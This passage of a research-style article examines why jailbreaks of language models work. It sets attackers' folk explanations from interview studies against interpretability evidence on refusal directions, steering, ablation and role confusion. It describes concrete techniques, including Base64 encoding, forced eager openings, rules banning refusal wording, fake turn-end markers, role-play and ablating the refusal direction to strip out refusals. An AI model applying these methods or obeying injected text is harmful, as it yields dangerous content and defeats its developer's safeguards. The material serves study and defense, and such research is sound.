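# Why jailbreaks work: attackers' explanations tested against evidence from inside language models

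## How models are trained to refuse and how researchers look inside them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The targets are mostly the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers train to refuse requests for help with things like building a weapon or writing malware. Known techniques include role-play, ciphers and strings of apparent gibberish. People who use them tend to explain their success by saying that the model mistakes who is speaking, that its training to help conflicts with its training to refuse, or that it fails to recognize a disguised request. These folk theories come from observing what goes into a model and what comes out. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can also record every number it computes between input and output, and change some of them to test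 whether an explanation holds.

### Where refusal comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. To answer a question, it selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well. The result, called a base model, can continue a news story or a chemistry textbook, but developers have not yet trained it to refuse requests.

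Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, documents the whole sequence, which makes Olmo a useful example. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developers collect example conversations and train the model to reproduce the assistant's side. When the user in an example asks for something dangerous, the assistant's reply is a refusal. These refusals are a small share of the training examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that re-ran part of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples at this stage, of which 10,957 come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should not comply.

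The next stage is preference tuning, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. These pairs can take little effort to produce. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Ai2 took many of Olmo 3's preferred answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a tiny model of the same family. For safety data, the model being trained can generate both answers itself. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, three answers are sampled for each harmful prompt, then one more with an instruction to refuse. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, an automatic scorer rewards the good ones, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

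*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at these stages. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests a model should refuse, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and was 3.9% at the end of reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning undid a little of it.

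### Safe partial answers and outside classifiers

Some developers no longer train for refusal alone. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's approach for GPT-5. They start with a weakness in its predecessor o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. Whether o3 refused depended on how the request sounded. When they gave it two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that was blunter about its purpose.

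Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. A response earns the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A perfectly helpful answer that seriously violates the policy has $s = 0$ and earns nothing. A curt refusal is safe but scores low on $h$, so it earns little. A refusal that explains itself and offers a useful alternative might score 0.6 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, and so earn 0.6. An earlier round of fine-tuning has already shown the model three ways to respond: a full answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a redirection. Yuan and colleagues then compared two models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model did better on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and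 about as well on openly malicious ones. For the study of jailbreaks this complicates the scoring, since a model that answers a dangerous question with a harmless overview has neither refused nor failed.

A commercial product also contains more than the model. OpenAI's *path to astra*, a 2026 account of preparing its Astra model for release, lists three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level safety classifiers, and offline threat detection. Since GPT-5.6, some of those classifiers have read the model's internal activations. Users see only the end result, so when an attack fails, they can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked it. An attack that worked last month can also stop working without anyone retraining the model. When an attack succeeds, every layer let it through, and the attacker learns little about why any one of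 them did. This is the main reason the evidence on mechanisms comes from open-weight models, which researchers can run without the surrounding classifiers. However, these models are mostly smaller and older than the ones attackers care about.

### Counting successes

Researchers report the strength of a jailbreak as its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, and the choice matters. Many early studies counted a success whenever the response did not open with a stock refusal. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, because a response can omit the stock refusal and still contain nothing useful. Mu tested six newer automated judges against human labels. On 330 responses in which the model had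 not refused outright, the judge that comes with the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with the humans 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it marked as successful jailbreaks were successful according to the human labels. The best of the six, JADES, splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. It wrongly marked 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes.

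Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what such errors do to the headline number. If an attack truly succeeds with probability $\alpha$, the expected success rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Take two models that both give in exactly half the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of the responses of each. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one model, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, the measured rates come out at 0.60 and 0.46. The first model looks distinctly less safe and isn't.

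The number of tries distorts comparisons even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The higher score used the best of 392 sampled responses to each request, while the lower score used a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$ of working at least once in 392 tries. The researchers also gave Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with a reputation for caution, plain harmful requests without a jailbreak, sending each one fifty times at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Differences within one experiment are more trustworthy if the judge and number of tries stay the same, though the judge may still err more often on one kind of attack than on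 another.

### The residual stream and directions in it

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token it holds a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on the token at position $i$ as

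$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information only from the current token and earlier ones. The second step (MLP, a small neural network) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final token determines the probabilities for the next token. The values these vectors take inside the model are called its activations.

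Software wraps the user's request in a chat template, whose role tags mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. A few template tokens therefore come between the last word of the request and the first word of the answer. Researchers who study refusal look at these tokens first, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not yet started its reply.

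A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some concept varies. The usual way to find one is the difference in means. Collect prompts that have a property, such as being harmful, and prompts that lack it, run the model on both sets, average the activations of each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{t \in D^{+}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{t \in D^{-}} x(t), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

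Suppose the residual stream had two numbers per token instead of thousands. Two harmful requests give the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is $r = (3, 4)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

The simplest tool to build from a direction is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Here the probe multiplies each activation by $\hat{r}$, component by component, and adds up the results. The harmful requests score 8.0 and 7.6 and the harmless ones 3.0 and 2.6, so a threshold of 5.3 classifies all four correctly.

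A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something other than what its builder intended, because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in vocabulary, length and topic, and a classifier will use any difference that separates them. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in codes, a probe for a prompt's content seemed to work on fourteen encodings by a standard statistical test. Only two of those results held up against a baseline in which decoding was impossible, so the study dropped its claims about mechanism and reported behaviour instead.

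### Steering and ablation

To learn what causes a behaviour, researchers change an activation and watch the output. Steering adds a direction to the activations of a running model:

$$x' = x + r$$

In the toy example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless activation (1, 3) gives (4, 7), the activation of the first harmful request. If the model now refuses, adding the direction can cause refusal.

Ablation removes a direction, by measuring how far an activation extends along it and subtracting that much:

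$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

For the harmful activation (4, 7), the extent $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Subtracting 8 times $\hat{r}$, or (4.8, 6.4), leaves (−0.8, 0.6). For the harmless activation (1, 3), the extent is 3, and subtracting (1.8, 2.4) also leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The activations for the other two requests both become (1.44, −1.08). The results can still be used to distinguish one pair of requests from the other, which might differ in topic, such as chemistry and computing, but not to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If a model stops refusing after this operation, its refusals depended on that direction.

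A direction inside a model can identify harmful prompts reliably and still be a poor tool for making the model refuse them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, under an attack that writes the opening of the model's answer for it. A monitor that read the harm direction flagged every harmful prompt and no harmless ones. Adding the same direction back in to restore refusal brought refusal of harmful prompts up to 71–83% at the best settings, but the model then also refused 40–50% of harmless prompts.

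### One direction for refusal

Most later work on refusal builds on a result by Arditi and colleagues, who combined these tools. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference in means at every layer and every template token after the instruction. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that, on separate validation prompts, best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They therefore chose the direction by intervening on the model rather than by measuring how well a probe could classify prompts.

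They then removed this refusal direction at every layer and every token while the model processed 100 harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The model refused far less often and gave unsafe answers instead. They also added the direction at a single layer while the model processed 100 harmless instructions, and it began to refuse those. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

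Building the ablation permanently into the parameters raised Qwen 7B's success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 7.0% on plain requests to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B rose from 0.0% to only 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), but reached 79.9% without it. Llama-2 70B reached 4.4% with the prompt and 62.9% without it. Refusal in the Llama-2 models therefore did not depend only on the direction, since a few lines of instruction could make up for much of what the edit removed. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic mostly stayed within the margin of error, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell consistently.

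Later tests have confirmed the effect but qualified it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applied the method to twelve models, made from three base models with four random seeds each. Removing the direction doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve, but no combination of layer and position passed Arditi and colleagues' selection criteria in more than five. Removing the direction can also affect other abilities more than they found. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports that ablating refusal cut accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.75 to 0.73 in Olmo 3. Whether one direction suffices is also in dispute, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for eleven kinds of refusal.

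### Copying activations from "bomb" to "cake"

Activation patching, unlike steering and ablation, doesn't require a known direction. It copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which of them cause a behaviour. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using two questions that differ in one word: how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They ran the model on the bomb question and stored its activations. Then they ran it on the cake question, replacing the activations at one token position in three neighbouring layers with the stored ones. If the model now refused to explain how to make a cake, the copied activations were enough to cause a refusal. They repeated this across all layers and token positions.

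Copying activations from before the word "bomb" had no effect, as expected, because attention uses only current and earlier tokens and the two runs are identical up to that word. These positions therefore served as a check on the set-up. At "bomb" itself, copying caused refusal even from the early layers, because it more or less inserts the word. At the next token, the question mark, copying from the early layers did nothing, but the effect rose to its peak in the middle layers. It weakened further along and partly recovered at the last token before the answer. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern across 40 pairs of prompts. They also had to guard against false positives, because at some positions copying made the model begin with "I'm", as its refusals do, but continue with "happy".

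In this model, then, the computation that produces refusal begins right after the harmful word, and the last position before the answer carries a weaker version of the signal. A transplant of this kind shows that an activation is enough to produce refusal in a new setting, but ablation is needed to test whether the original refusal would have failed without it.

### Judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it

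Arditi and colleagues said they did not know what their direction represented. It might represent refusal, but it could just as well represent harm or danger. Their data could not distinguish these possibilities, because a chat model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in such a set and answers nearly all the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, all worded plainly, without jailbreaks. They compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them, and so did those for harmless requests. At the end of the template, the activations clustered by whether the model refused, so harmful requests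 that it was about to answer lay among the harmless ones. The difference in means at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction, distinct from the refusal direction at the later one. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1, where 1 means that the directions coincide and 0 that they are at right angles.

This kind of grouping is only correlational evidence. The later position may also encode harmfulness, and the model may answer some harmful requests because it misclassifies them there. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection themselves in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Ordinary steering cannot resolve it, because adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse.

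They therefore changed the question so that the two directions would predict opposite replies. In what they call the reply inversion task, they append a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so it has to use a word of agreement for harmful requests and a word of refusal for harmless ones. When asked about making a cake, the model replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the reply to "Certainly", as expected if the model now treats cakes as dangerous, but adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". When asked about making a bomb, the model replies "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". The harmfulness direction thus shifts the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction makes words of refusal more likely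 regardless of that judgement.

One reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected online that "No" is a correct answer to the question here and hardly a refusal. The authors largely agreed, replying that "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, which may be as shallow as eliciting the tokens that models learned to refuse with. That seems right, and it suggests caution about interpreting the direction as a decision in any deep sense.

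The separation has held up fairly well. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found both directions in five model families, though how far apart they are depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B they are closely aligned around layer 12 and diverge most in the late layers. Reblitz-Richardson found the two nearly at right angles in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The evidence for the causal half of the claim is weaker. In Reblitz-Richardson's version of the inversion test, the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a rerun that matched its strength to that of random directions used as a control.

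Zhao and colleagues also applied their two measurements to jailbreak prompts. The refusal signal was lower for all of them, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. These measurements can be used to test attackers' explanations. If an attack works as a disguise, the harmfulness signal at the end of the request should drop towards that of an innocent question. If the signal stays high and the model answers anyway, the disguise did not hide the harm, and the attack must take effect somewhere between the point where the model detects the harm and its reply.

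## How attackers explain their own successes

Attackers seldom explain their successes clearly enough to give a prediction that an experiment on a model's activations could test. Probably the fullest record of what they believe is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which draws on interviews with 28 people who had made language models break their rules. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the journal PLOS ONE published the study in January 2025.

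### Twenty-eight interviews

The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included machine learning engineers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Participants described the activity in their own terms, and after the first interview the researchers made sure to ask for a live demonstration.

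The analysis used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from what participants say instead of testing a hypothesis set in advance. Two authors annotated three interviews together and then recruited one of those three interviewees as a third coder. The coders divided ten more interviews among themselves and annotated another two jointly to align their judgements. The first author annotated the remaining 13. Their first pass produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 passages.

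The passages about methods yielded 12 strategies with 35 techniques, in five groups. Language strategies change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or inserting a marker that makes the user's turn appear to end. Rhetorical strategies resemble ways of manipulating people, such as distracting them or asking for slightly more each time. In "possible worlds" strategies, the attacker describes a setting with other rules, such as an imaginary computer with no restrictions. Fictionalizing uses existing genres and characters, and includes poems, games and role-play. The last group, stratagems, includes regenerating the response, starting a new conversation and asking the model for ideas.

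*SoK* (2026), a later catalogue of prompt injection attacks, excludes most of the stratagems from its classification because they are ways to search for a working prompt rather than construct one. An attacker can regenerate a response without any theory of how the model works, and one who changes a few words between attempts may well credit the new wording for a success that came from trying repeatedly.

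Inie and colleagues studied how people who attack language models define the activity, why they do it and which strategies they use. Their research questions did not include why the attacks work, so participants mostly explained this in passing, often with metaphors.

### Metaphors as theories of the model

The most common metaphor was a fortress. Participants spoke of "bypassing the guard" and "getting around the walls". On this view, refusal is a barrier in front of a model that would otherwise answer, and a successful attack gets past it. This is accurate for the separate classifiers around a commercial model. If it were also true of the model itself, some internal check would inspect each request, and a jailbreak would work by not triggering it.

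In the next metaphor, the model is an object in space that attackers push in some direction or, in one participant's words, "into a corner". On this view, refusal is a matter of degree, and every piece of context moves the model a little. One participant described asking how to get more paper clips, then a thousand tons of them, then a million tons, until the model would discuss converting all the matter on Earth into paper clips. The metaphor resembles how researchers treat activations, as points that move when a direction is added to them, but nothing in the interviews suggests that participants had this in mind.

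A third metaphor compared the model to a cake. One participant first described an "ethics layer that they put on top of it", then corrected himself and said, in roughly those words, that the developers had "baked it into" the model. The first version implies that the ethics could be removed without damaging the rest of the model, and the second implies that they could not.

Some participants went beyond metaphor and named a cause:

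- One explained that a stop marker can "get the model to believe that the user input is over", so that the model takes whatever follows as a new instruction. Another gave the underlying reason: developers have no way to tell a model which part of its input to distrust.
- A participant who relied on distraction said that the model "attaches to contexts". If the attacker shifts the context, the model associates the situation with other priorities and the request gets through.
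- Someone had set up a model to screen prompts by playing a named safety researcher, and an attacker defeated the check by writing that the researcher had died. For the participant who told this story, the check was "nothing more than a narrative that it continued".
- Another participant thought that many attacks come down to presenting the forbidden task in an innocuous context.

These accounts aren't always consistent, even within one interview. One participant, P14, treated the model as a kind of person, writing prompts as if for someone diligent with a high school education. But he also gave a statistical explanation, that careful, professional wording helps because "bad questions tend to elicit bad answers" in the internet text that models learn from. P07 touched on the idea of competing goals when he remarked that being helpful may be "antithetical to the goal of being harmless", but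 he was talking about harm in general, not about why an attack works.

### Spells and alchemy

Others declined to explain anything. One participant called the activity scrying, another called it alchemy and a third called it spellcasting, while P07 compared it to hacking at something with a machete. P19, who liked to call prompts spells and models demons, traced the habit to a joke that machine learning is "more like alchemy than science". He rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what their tools do, and said he had something more like a "pile of powders and potions".

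He said this attitude kept him honest and stopped him from believing his own hype about the models. Nobody outside the companies could look inside ChatGPT, so admitting ignorance was arguably the most accurate position. He still had a working theory, which was that an attacker should first summon the thing by setting the scene, and only then command it. In effect, he was claiming that the model adopts a character before it considers the request.

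Participants' working conditions made it hard to learn from experience why an attack worked. Companies patched their models constantly, and participants saw attacks stop working from one week to the next. Most kept no structured record of prompts or responses, so they had little basis for comparing successes with failures. One professional could not recall a model his team had failed to break, and if every attempt succeeds eventually, an attacker has few chances to find out that an explanation is wrong.

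### How far the interviews can be trusted

The participants described the first weeks of ChatGPT and its predecessors, and Inie and colleagues say that many of the techniques no longer work on popular models. The explanations are self-reports, although the live demonstrations tied some of them to actual attacks. The researchers mostly avoided counting who said what because they wanted to map the range of practices, so the study shows that some attackers held a given belief, but not how common it was.

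The sample was small, and 24 of the 28 participants were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to take part. Jailbreaking does seem to be a mostly male activity. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, women made up 26% of those who had tried it and 42.2% of the whole sample. I expect beliefs about why jailbreaks work to depend more on how close-knit the community is than on its gender balance.

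P19 estimated that the active core was a dozen or so people on Twitter, who adopted each other's ideas in group chats. Twenty-eight explanations from such a circle are far from independent.

Later interview studies have mostly recorded practices. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse the datasets of harmful prompts with which researchers test models. The 21 codes they used to analyze the interviews cover matters such as definitions of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), sources of data and ways of judging harm, but not why attacks work. Twenty of the 22 participants described their work as a search through the space of possible prompts, and a search needs only a way to score the results, not an explanation of them. Participants occasionally expressed beliefs about causes.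 One said that a request the model refuses outright can succeed over several turns that conceal its purpose.

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li asked 17 practitioners in China about their daily routines, strategies and organizations. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) examined the behaviour and strategies of 92 people who were asked to write jailbreaks. The interviews from the winter of 2022–23 remain the main source for attackers' own theories.

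### Two hypotheses from researchers

A few months after those interviews, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, turned such intuitions into two hypotheses about safety training. They tested the hypotheses on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which newer models have since replaced.

The first hypothesis is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, OpenAI maximized a quantity of roughly this form:

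$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the term with $\gamma$ rewards it for continuing to predict ordinary text $z$ well. Safety is part of the objective only through $r$, so training always trades it off against the other terms. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model or more data would not remove this trade-off.

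Attackers built prompts to exploit the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful requests. One attack tells the model to begin its answer with an eager, harmless-looking phrase. Training to follow instructions favours writing the phrase, and a refusal would be unlikely to follow such an opening. Another attack imposes style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

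The second hypothesis, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining gives a model abilities that safety training doesn't cover. For example, large models learn from web text to read Base64, a standard way to encode data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Safety training probably contains no harmful requests in Base64, so a model may be able to follow one without having learned to refuse it.

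Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests, which they took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They labelled the responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. For some attacks they also ran altered versions as controls:

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Eager opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
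| Rules that exclude refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the answer in Base64 | 6% | 3% |

The controls show that the content of the instructions matters, at least for GPT-4, although with 32 requests, 22% and 6% amount to seven successes and two. The Base64 results fit Wei and colleagues' hypothesis less well. If safety training doesn't cover encoded requests, encoding the request alone should be enough, but when only the request was encoded, Claude refused 31 of the 32 requests and GPT-4 refused 28. The attack also needed the answer to be in Base64. They suggested that the part of the answer already written affects whether the model goes on to refuse, which the eager opening also exploits. Their main example of mismatched generalization therefore seems to depend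 partly on the mechanism they proposed for competing objectives.

Combining methods worked best. An attack that combined the eager opening, the rules against refusal wording, Base64 and several constraints on style and format succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on each model. A popular role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and Claude refused even a harmless control request when it came with such a prompt.

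### Why a working attack says little about its cause

A false theory can lead to effective action. People once drained swamps because they blamed malaria on the bad air there, and malaria declined because mosquitoes lost their breeding grounds.

As evidence, the attacks in *Jailbroken* have the same weakness. An eager opening would also succeed if the model took on a compliant character, or if it continued a familiar pattern without any conflict between goals. A request in Base64 might succeed because the model doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes it but never learned to refuse in that setting. Base64 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read it, but this doesn't decide between the explanations either, since none of them predicts that a model will answer a request it can't understand. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that, with closed models, they were limited to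 "indirect confirmation", and called for studies of open ones.

Later papers have often been less careful. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey, presents the two hypotheses as the mechanisms behind jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats the success of combined attacks as validation of mismatched generalization, although a combination can succeed for any of the reasons that the attacks in it do. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious. It calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for failure are not understood well enough.

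The hypotheses can also fit very different results. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) asked four models to carry out what it described to them as authorized penetration testing. None refused in 400 trials, without any jailbreak, and the paper calls this "consistent with" Wei and colleagues' framework. If the framework fits both models that give in to jailbreaks and models that comply without one, it rules out very little. An earlier draft had reported that Claude Sonnet refused 42% of the time. An audit then traced all 91 supposed refusals to capacity failures in Anthropic's service, which shows how easily outside observers can misjudge even whether a model refused.

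Researchers introduced the terms "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization", and people who write for attackers then adopted them. According to Mesmer's blog, once readers grasp the two ideas, "jailbreaks stop looking like random internet spells". The notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast episode with the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, describe jailbreaking as "99% intuition and bonding with the model", but also speak of pulling models "out-of-distribution", a machine learning term for inputs unlike the training data. These examples are thin evidence of how attackers in general think. But an attacker who now gives the same explanation as a researcher may have learned it from researchers, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent support.

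### Eight explanations and their predictions

Together, the interviews and the two hypotheses give eight explanations specific enough to test. Mismatched generalization has to be split into two explanations because models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model might miss the harm in an unfamiliar kind of request, which is the disguise explanation, or it might not have learned to refuse that kind of request, which the table lists as unfamiliar style.

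A high harmfulness signal with a low refusal signal is evidence against the disguise explanation. Several of the other explanations fit this pattern, so choosing among them requires interventions as well as measurements.

| Explanation | What researchers should see inside the model if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated speaker: the model mistakes who is speaking | A probe for the speaker assigns the attacker's text to the system or the model, despite its role tag, and attacks succeed more often when it does | The probe still assigns the text to the user when the attack succeeds |
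| Persona: the model takes on a character with other rules | Activations move away from those of the usual assistant, and moving them back restores refusal | Attacks succeed without such a shift, or refusal stays absent after researchers reverse it |
| Competing goals: another trained goal outweighs refusal | The harmfulness signal stays high while identifiable components push towards answering, and ablating them restores refusal | The harmfulness signal drops, or no component pushes against refusal |
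| Disguise: the model does not recognize the harm | The harmfulness signal at the end of the request falls to the level of an innocent question | The signal stays high and the model answers anyway |
| Unfamiliar style: safety training never covered this form | Activations lie far from those of plainly worded harmful requests, and the refusal signal weakens with the distance | Equally unusual wording leaves refusal intact |
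| Distraction: other material draws the model away from the harmful part | Attention to the harmful words falls, and restoring it brings refusal back | Attention to those words stays the same, or restoring it changes nothing |
| Human-like persuasion: arguments move the model as they would a person | The model's internal judgement of the request changes, and sound arguments change it more than empty ones | Nonsense of the same length and tone works as well, or refusal falls while the judgement stays the same |
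| Thin safety layer: refusal is a small addition to a model that is otherwise unchanged | Safety training alters few components or few token positions, and a small edit removes refusal but leaves other abilities intact | Refusal depends on many parts of the model, and removing it damages other abilities |

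## Text that imitates a trusted speaker

The attacker who told Inie and colleagues that developers can't mark input as untrusted had a point. A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, any web page it has fetched and its own earlier words as one stream of tokens, and processes them all through the same layers. If the model mistakes an attacker's text for something its developer, its user or the model itself wrote, it may give that text authority the attacker doesn't have.

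Attackers call this prompt injection. P13 told the interviewers about a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. He explained the attack to someone, who then got the site to produce pictures of beheaded people. P13 knew of no fix, and he thought nobody should build certain applications until one existed.

Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking but often has a different aim. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's files. The model would rightly forward them if the user asked, so the attacker only needs the model to mistake the instruction for the user's. A jailbreak asks for something the model should refuse any user, and the person typing it is already the user. Mistaken identity can therefore explain a jailbreak only if the model mistakes the text for that of a source it trusts more than the user, such as the developer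 or its own reasoning.

### Role tags and the order of authority

In current models, the chat template's role tags mark up to five roles: the system prompt, the user, the tool (output from a web search or another program), the assistant's answers and, in models that reason before answering, the reasoning, or chain of thought. Software inserts the tags, so people typing into a chat window can't normally produce real ones.

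Before role tags were introduced, users wrote "User:" and "Assistant:" in plain text to get a model to answer a question instead of continuing it with another question (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). The model had to infer whose turn it was from wording and layout, as it presumably does with any dialogue in its pretraining text.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so that a stranger's code can reach private data. It proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Under this scheme, the system prompt outranks the user, and models should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models also learn this deference unintentionally from ordinary training data,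 because in most examples the assistant does what the system prompt asks.

Models often don't follow this order. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, gave three open models a system instruction and a user instruction that contradicted each other, such as one asking for an answer in English and the other for an answer in French. The models followed the system instruction in only 4% to 18% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. Adding a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to always follow it raised this to 32% at best. The outputs alone don't show whether the models failed to register which instruction came from the developer, or registered it and followed the user anyway.

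### Probes trained on identical text

Ye and colleagues argue that the failure is one of perception, and they built a role probe to measure it. The probe estimates a token's role from the activations at that token. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for the probe because their tags and style always match. Text tagged as the user's sounds like a user, and text tagged as reasoning sounds like someone thinking aloud, so the probe could learn to detect style rather than tags.

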